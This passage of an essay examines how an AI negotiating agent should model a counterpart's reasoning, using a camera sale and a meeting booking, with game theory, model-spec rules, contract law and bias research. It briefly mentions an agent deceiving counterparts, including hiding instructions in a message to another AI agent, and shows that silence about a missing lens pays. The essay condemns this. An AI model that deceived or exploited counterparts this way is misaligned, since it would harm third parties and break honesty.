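The agent in the top row needs better forecasts. The agent in the middle row overestimates how often a $20 offer will succeed, but this does not affect its offer. The agent in the bottom row already has good forecasts and needs to base its offer on them.

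Liu and colleagues object to judging players by payoff because the better reasoner can earn less. In one of their games, a player who perfectly predicts a naive opponent earns 0.5 while the opponent earns 3. This is a good reason not to compare the two players' earnings, but it does not apply to the formula, which compares the agent's payoff with the most the agent could have earned in the same position.

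**Comparison with deployment logs.** Za and colleagues warn that current tests do little to predict how agents will behave in use. A developer should therefore record the agent's forecasts in real negotiations and compare them with counterparts' replies. If the agent gave 500 offers an 80% chance of acceptance and counterparts accepted only 300, its forecasts were 20 percentage points too high. An agent that forecasts well in tests but badly in the logs has probably trained and practised with counterparts unlike the real ones.

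The logs contain replies only to offers that the agent made. If it always offers $50, the developer cannot tell from the logs whether $40 would have been enough. When the agent expects two offers to be about equally good for the user, it could choose between them at random, and the developer would learn how people respond to both.

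## What an assistant should assume on a user's behalf

After testing an agent's forecasts, a developer must still decide what the agent should assume when a forecast is unreliable and how it may use a good one. The agent could assume that its counterpart reasons well, predict the counterpart's behavior from data, hedge across several types of counterpart, or structure the deal so that the counterpart's reasoning hardly matters.

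In one example, the agent sells a user's camera to a stranger. The listing is for the body without a lens. Such cameras usually sell for about $200, and the user would rather keep it than accept less than $150. In the other, the agent arranges a meeting with someone whose AI agent manages their calendar. The user's agent doesn't know which model the other agent runs on. It also has to book a room, which costs $60 today or $70 tomorrow, with no refunds.

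### Presume that the counterpart reasons well

An agent that presumes competence assumes the stranger has read the listing and knows what cameras cost. It asks $200, because a well-informed buyer would ignore a higher price. It books the room when the other agent replies that Friday at 9 works.

The best argument for this position is respect. People are entitled to make their own decisions, and an agent that assumes a stranger is slow may talk down to them or quietly raise the price. Assuming that counterparts are rational also removes one reason to deceive the agent, since they gain nothing by pretending to be weak if the agent never looks for weakness.

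But the user pays when the presumption is wrong. Booking today saves $10 if both agents mean the same nine o'clock and wastes $60 if they don't. By the threshold formula, the agent should be at least 86% sure that they mean the same time before it books. If their calendars use different time zones, it is doubtful that the agent can be that sure.

A defender of the presumption of rationality can reply that respecting a stranger means letting them decide, and that the agent can do this while still checking that they understand the choice. I find this convincing as an ethical argument, but it means giving up the presumption as a way to predict what the stranger will do.

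### Predict people as the data show them

Suppose records of similar sales show that 80% of buyers haggle. They open at $160 whatever the asking price, then settle halfway between the two. The other 20% compare prices and leave if the asking price is above $200, in which case the user keeps a camera they value at $150.

| Asking price | Result with a haggler | Result with a comparer | Average if 80% haggle | Largest shortfall |
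|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $180 | $200 | $184 | $30 |
| $260 | $210 | $150 | $198 | $50 |

An agent that trusts the records asks for $260. It would handle the meeting the same way, by checking how often both sides had turned up after replies like "Friday at 9 works".

The user wants a good result, and models fitted to people's choices predict those choices better than equilibrium does. But the data may come from different counterparts. If only 60% of this marketplace's buyers haggle, $200 is the better price, by $188 to $186. Records of other scheduling agents may also be useless for one that runs on a model released last month. This is a good reason to treat the records as a first estimate and update it, but not to ignore them, because the agent has to assume something.

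An agent needs to forecast a stranger's mistakes to warn the stranger about them, although some people will object to the forecast because the agent could also use it to exploit those mistakes.

### Hedge across types and cap the loss

A hedging agent asks for $200, which limits its largest shortfall to $30 instead of $50, and it refuses anything below $150. For the meeting, it looks for a refundable room, even if it costs slightly more, and keeps a second time free until both sides have confirmed.

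This agent doesn't have to be right about the stranger, but its caution costs the user an average of $14 per sale if the records are accurate. The user can decide whether the protection is worth that cost. The guarantees behind safe exploitation don't cover a camera sale, but a price floor or a spending limit doesn't depend on them.

Limiting the user's loss does not protect the counterpart. For example, an agent can protect its user and still sell a camera to someone who mistakenly thinks it comes with a lens.

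### Make the counterpart's reasoning matter less

The agent can also choose an arrangement in which poor and good reasoners would act the same way. The economist Shengwu Li formalized this idea in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a player might first depart from it, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

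Suppose a buyer values the camera at $220. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidding $220 is a dominant strategy. But it isn't obviously dominant, because the worst result of bidding $220 is to lose the auction, while the best result of bidding $240 is to win the camera for almost nothing. To see that $220 is still the right bid, the buyer has to go through the rivals' possible bids case by case.

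In an auction where the price rises until only one bidder is left, a buyer who values the item at $220 doesn't need to reason case by case. At $200, dropping out earns nothing, and staying in until $220 can't do worse. Above $220, staying in can only lose money. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who cannot reason case by case can still recognise it as dominant. The safe guess of 0 in the two-person guessing game fails this test, which may help explain why so many people miss it.

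Li also tested the idea in the laboratory. In one comparison, people took money prizes in order of priority, either by submitting ranked lists or by picking in turn. Everybody submitting a list should have ranked the prizes from largest to smallest, but mistakes changed the outcome in about a third of the games with lists, compared with fewer than a tenth of the games where people picked in turn.

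For the camera, the simplest such arrangement is a firm price. If the price is $200, the buyer only has to decide whether the camera is worth that much. For the meeting, the agent can list three times that suit its user equally well and let the other agent pick one. If both agents instead scored each possible time out of ten and chose the one with the highest total, each could gain by exaggerating its scores, and how much to exaggerate would depend on how the other agent reasons.

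A firm price is simple, but it can prevent a sale that would have left both sides better off, such as when the price is $200 and the buyer would pay at most $180. This is hard to avoid. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that, without an outside subsidy, fixed prices are essentially the only way for two people to trade if each is to have a dominant strategy whatever the item is worth to them. The agent often can't choose the rules anyway, because the marketplace has already set them.

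An agent that has to haggle can still state the facts plainly. Obvious rules don't help a buyer who is wrong about what is in the box, so the agent also needs a confirmation step. People often answer "yes" without reading, so a specific question, such as which lens the buyer plans to use, works better than a yes-or-no question. The answer will probably reveal any confusion.

### Where the positions disagree

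Now suppose a stranger offers $320 for the camera and says they need it for a wedding on Saturday. A camera body with a lens usually sells for about that much. The agent estimates a 90% chance that the buyer thinks a lens is included.

| Position | Asking price | Offer of $320 | "Friday at 9 works" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume competence | $200 | Accept, since the listing was clear | Book the room now |
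| Predict from data | $260 | Expect a misunderstanding, then do whatever pays | Book if such replies are reliable at least 86% of the time |
| Hedge and cap | $200, with a floor of $150 | Accept, but set money aside for a refund | Find a refundable room |
| Make reasoning matter less | $200, firm | Point out that there is no lens and ask again | Send back the full date and time zone, and book after a reply |

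Self-interest doesn't necessarily lead the agent to speak up. Suppose three in ten confused buyers would return the camera, at a cost of $40 to the user, and the rest would grumble and keep it. Saying nothing then earns the user

0.1 × 320 + 0.9 × [0.3 × (150 − 40) + 0.7 × 320] = $263

on average. If the agent explains and the confused buyers still want the body at $200, the user gets 0.1 × 320 + 0.9 × 200 = $212. Honesty costs $51, so the agent needs a reason other than profit to be honest.

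In these two cases, the fourth position is the best place to start. Confirming the lens or the time zone takes only a sentence and works with careless, inexperienced and shrewd counterparts. The assistant still needs forecasts to set the price, which confirmation cannot do, and limits on losses matter most when the forecasts are poor.

### Predicting, preventing, profiting and causing

An agent can do four different things with a counterpart's mistake, and it owes something different to each side in each case.

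Predicting whether a counterpart will reason rationally harms nobody. The agent owes its user an accurate forecast, and it owes the counterpart a forecast based on what they have written or done.

An agent should first protect its user from a counterpart's mistakes. If the other scheduling agent tends to mix up time zones, the user's agent should make sure the user doesn't pay $60 for a meeting room and find no one else there. The agent should also warn the counterpart when doing so takes little effort and the mistake is about the deal itself. If the counterpart is buying a camera from the user, the agent doesn't have to become their adviser or find them a better one. The same applies when the confused counterpart is an AI agent, because a person will usually bear the loss.

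Profiting from a counterpart's mistake is the difficult case, since some mistakes are part of ordinary trade. A buyer who pays $230 for a camera because they didn't look at other listings has made a poor bargain, but they know what they are buying. A buyer who wrongly expects the camera to include a lens has not agreed to the sale that the agent is about to complete. A stranger buying a camera also hasn't agreed, as poker players do, to let others exploit their errors.

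The legal scholar Anthony Kronman defended some profits of this kind in 1978. He argued that people who work to acquire information should be able to profit from it, because otherwise they would stop gathering it. A dealer who spends years learning to recognise rare cameras needn't share that knowledge with every seller. But this argument hardly applies to an agent that notices a buyer's confusion about a lens. The agent got that information from the buyer's message without any work, and nobody benefits from encouraging agents to look for more of it.

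Scale makes the problem worse, because a widely used model that has learned to keep quiet will do so in every sale where silence is profitable, while a human seller who keeps quiet about a lens gains only once.

Causing a counterpart's mistake is wrong, whatever the user gains. An agent creates the mistake it then exploits if it photographs a camera with a lens that isn't included in the sale, invents a rival bidder, or hides instructions in a message to another AI agent. Loyalty to the user doesn't justify this, because users have no right to deceive and so can't give one to an agent.

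### What developers' rules and the law require

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A user who writes "get as much as you can for my camera" has probably not thought about confused buyers.

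Care is one of the five values in OpenAI's revised Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. Both apply to a buyer as well as to the user. But most of the rules are defaults, as Constantin notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), and users and developers can change them. The firm limits apply only where people need protection.

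The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had a more specific rule that by default the assistant "should not mislead the user, developer, or third parties", whether through false statements or deliberate omissions. The wording on omissions referred to the *user's* understanding, so it is less clear how much the assistant had to volunteer to a buyer. A vague wish for a high price was not enough to override the rule. Explicit instructions could, though OpenAI warned that misleading others might violate its usage policies.

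Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He regrets that users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects. Under the new version, the model must also treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test, so an agent can't excuse cheating a buyer by supposing that the buyer is simulated.

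Under these rules, the agent still represents its user and is not a neutral judge between buyer and seller. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that the company wants its models to follow a chain of command from OpenAI to developers to users, rather than pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. An agent that gave a poorer buyer a discount without asking its user would be spending the user's money to act on its own view of justice.

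Anthropic draws a similar line in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation", but should not represent that party's interests. Anthropic also counts not deceiving third parties on behalf of a principal (someone whose instructions Claude acts on) among the standards of a good professional. Claude could therefore keep the user's $150 minimum secret, but should not claim the minimum is $190.

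Consumer law gives buyers further protection, mainly against businesses. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 usually judges a practice by its effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and careful. It applies a stricter test when a trader could foresee distorting the decisions of a group made especially vulnerable by "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". It also forbids traders to exploit a misfortune that they know is serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. A shop's agent has to follow these rules, but someone selling one old camera is normally not a trader, so the rules would not apply.

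Contract law can apply to private sales too. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers in London offered hare skins at a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. There were about three skins to a pound, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. The court held that there was no contract because the buyer must have known about the mistake. English courts are much less willing to release someone from a contract if they understood the terms but misjudged the quality or value of the goods.

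This rule is harder to apply when software makes the deal, because a court has to decide who knew about the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and refused to treat the trades as void for mistake. That program followed fixed rules, whereas a language model may write in its log that the buyer seems to expect a lens. Courts have yet to settle whether the user then counts as knowing this.

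### Guessing ability from group membership

A stranger's age, sex, nationality or accent is poor evidence of whether they are confused. Suppose 60% of older buyers and 52% of younger ones misread a certain kind of listing. The best yes-or-no guess is that the buyer has misread it, whatever their age. The agent would learn far more by asking one question about the lens.

Common beliefs about groups can also be wrong, as Beard, Beil and Mataga found when they compared Japanese and American participants. Even a person's own test scores do not reliably predict how many steps they will reason.

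Using averages would be unfair even if they were accurate, because a careful buyer would pay for other people's mistakes and might never find out. For example, in a 1995 study, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent pairs of testers to car dealers more than 300 times with the same bargaining script, and the dealers quoted lower prices to white men than to Black or female testers.

Language models can repeat the pattern without being told to. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Amit Haim, Alejandro Salinas and Julian Nyarko asked models for advice in situations such as negotiating over a car, and varied only the other person's name. The advice systematically disadvantaged people with names common among women and racial minorities. Adding a relevant number to the prompt counteracted the bias, but other details had mixed effects. A developer should therefore give a selling agent a price guide and withhold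 the buyer's name until the agent has set its price.

Forbidding an agent to consider age is consistent with the European directive, which refers to age but uses group membership to protect people, not to charge them more. An agent can usually provide the same protection without sorting anyone, by giving every buyer the clear description that the most easily confused buyer would need. It should also respond to what a particular person does, for example by giving a simpler answer to someone who asks the same question three times, whatever their age.

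### When to stop and ask the user

An agent that asked about every doubt would be no use, so it has to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the cost of interrupting. In the camera example, the better asking price flips from $200 to $260 when the share of hagglers passes 62.5%. At exactly that share, the two prices do equally well on average, and knowing in advance whether the next buyer haggles would be worth

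0.625 × $30 = $18.75

No answer from the user could be worth more than that, and the user probably doesn't know how this stranger bargains. If the assistant's choice changes depending on how it models the counterpart, that is a reason to ask the user only if a good deal of money depends on the choice and the user has something to add. Users can often tell the assistant about their own wishes, such as whether they would give up $14 on average for a more predictable sale.

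An agent has much more reason to ask when the stakes are high or it can't undo the step. If the item were a house, the same percentage error could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes an example from OpenAI's new text in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed. The change may be innocent, but if it isn't, the payment may be impossible to recover.

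An assistant should ask the user even when it can predict the answer well. In the October 2026 text that Mowshowitz quotes, the model must not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". An agent that is 95% sure its user would accept a low offer for a family heirloom should still ask.

The assistant can ask many of its questions before it starts work. The 2025 Spec called for an agreed scope that set out what the assistant could do, what it could spend and when it had to pause. For the camera, the user could name a lowest price and say how long they will wait. OpenAI also warned that constant requests for approval could train users to confirm everything automatically, so that the agent would have permission for actions the user had not really decided on.

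When the agent does interrupt the user, it should name the assumption its choice depends on. For the room, it could explain that booking now saves $10 but wastes $60 if the other side meant 9 o'clock in New York, and that it plans to wait for confirmation. If the user doesn't reply, the agent should take the step it can reverse. It should record its assumptions even when everything seems to be going well, because the people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't notice they were getting worse prices.
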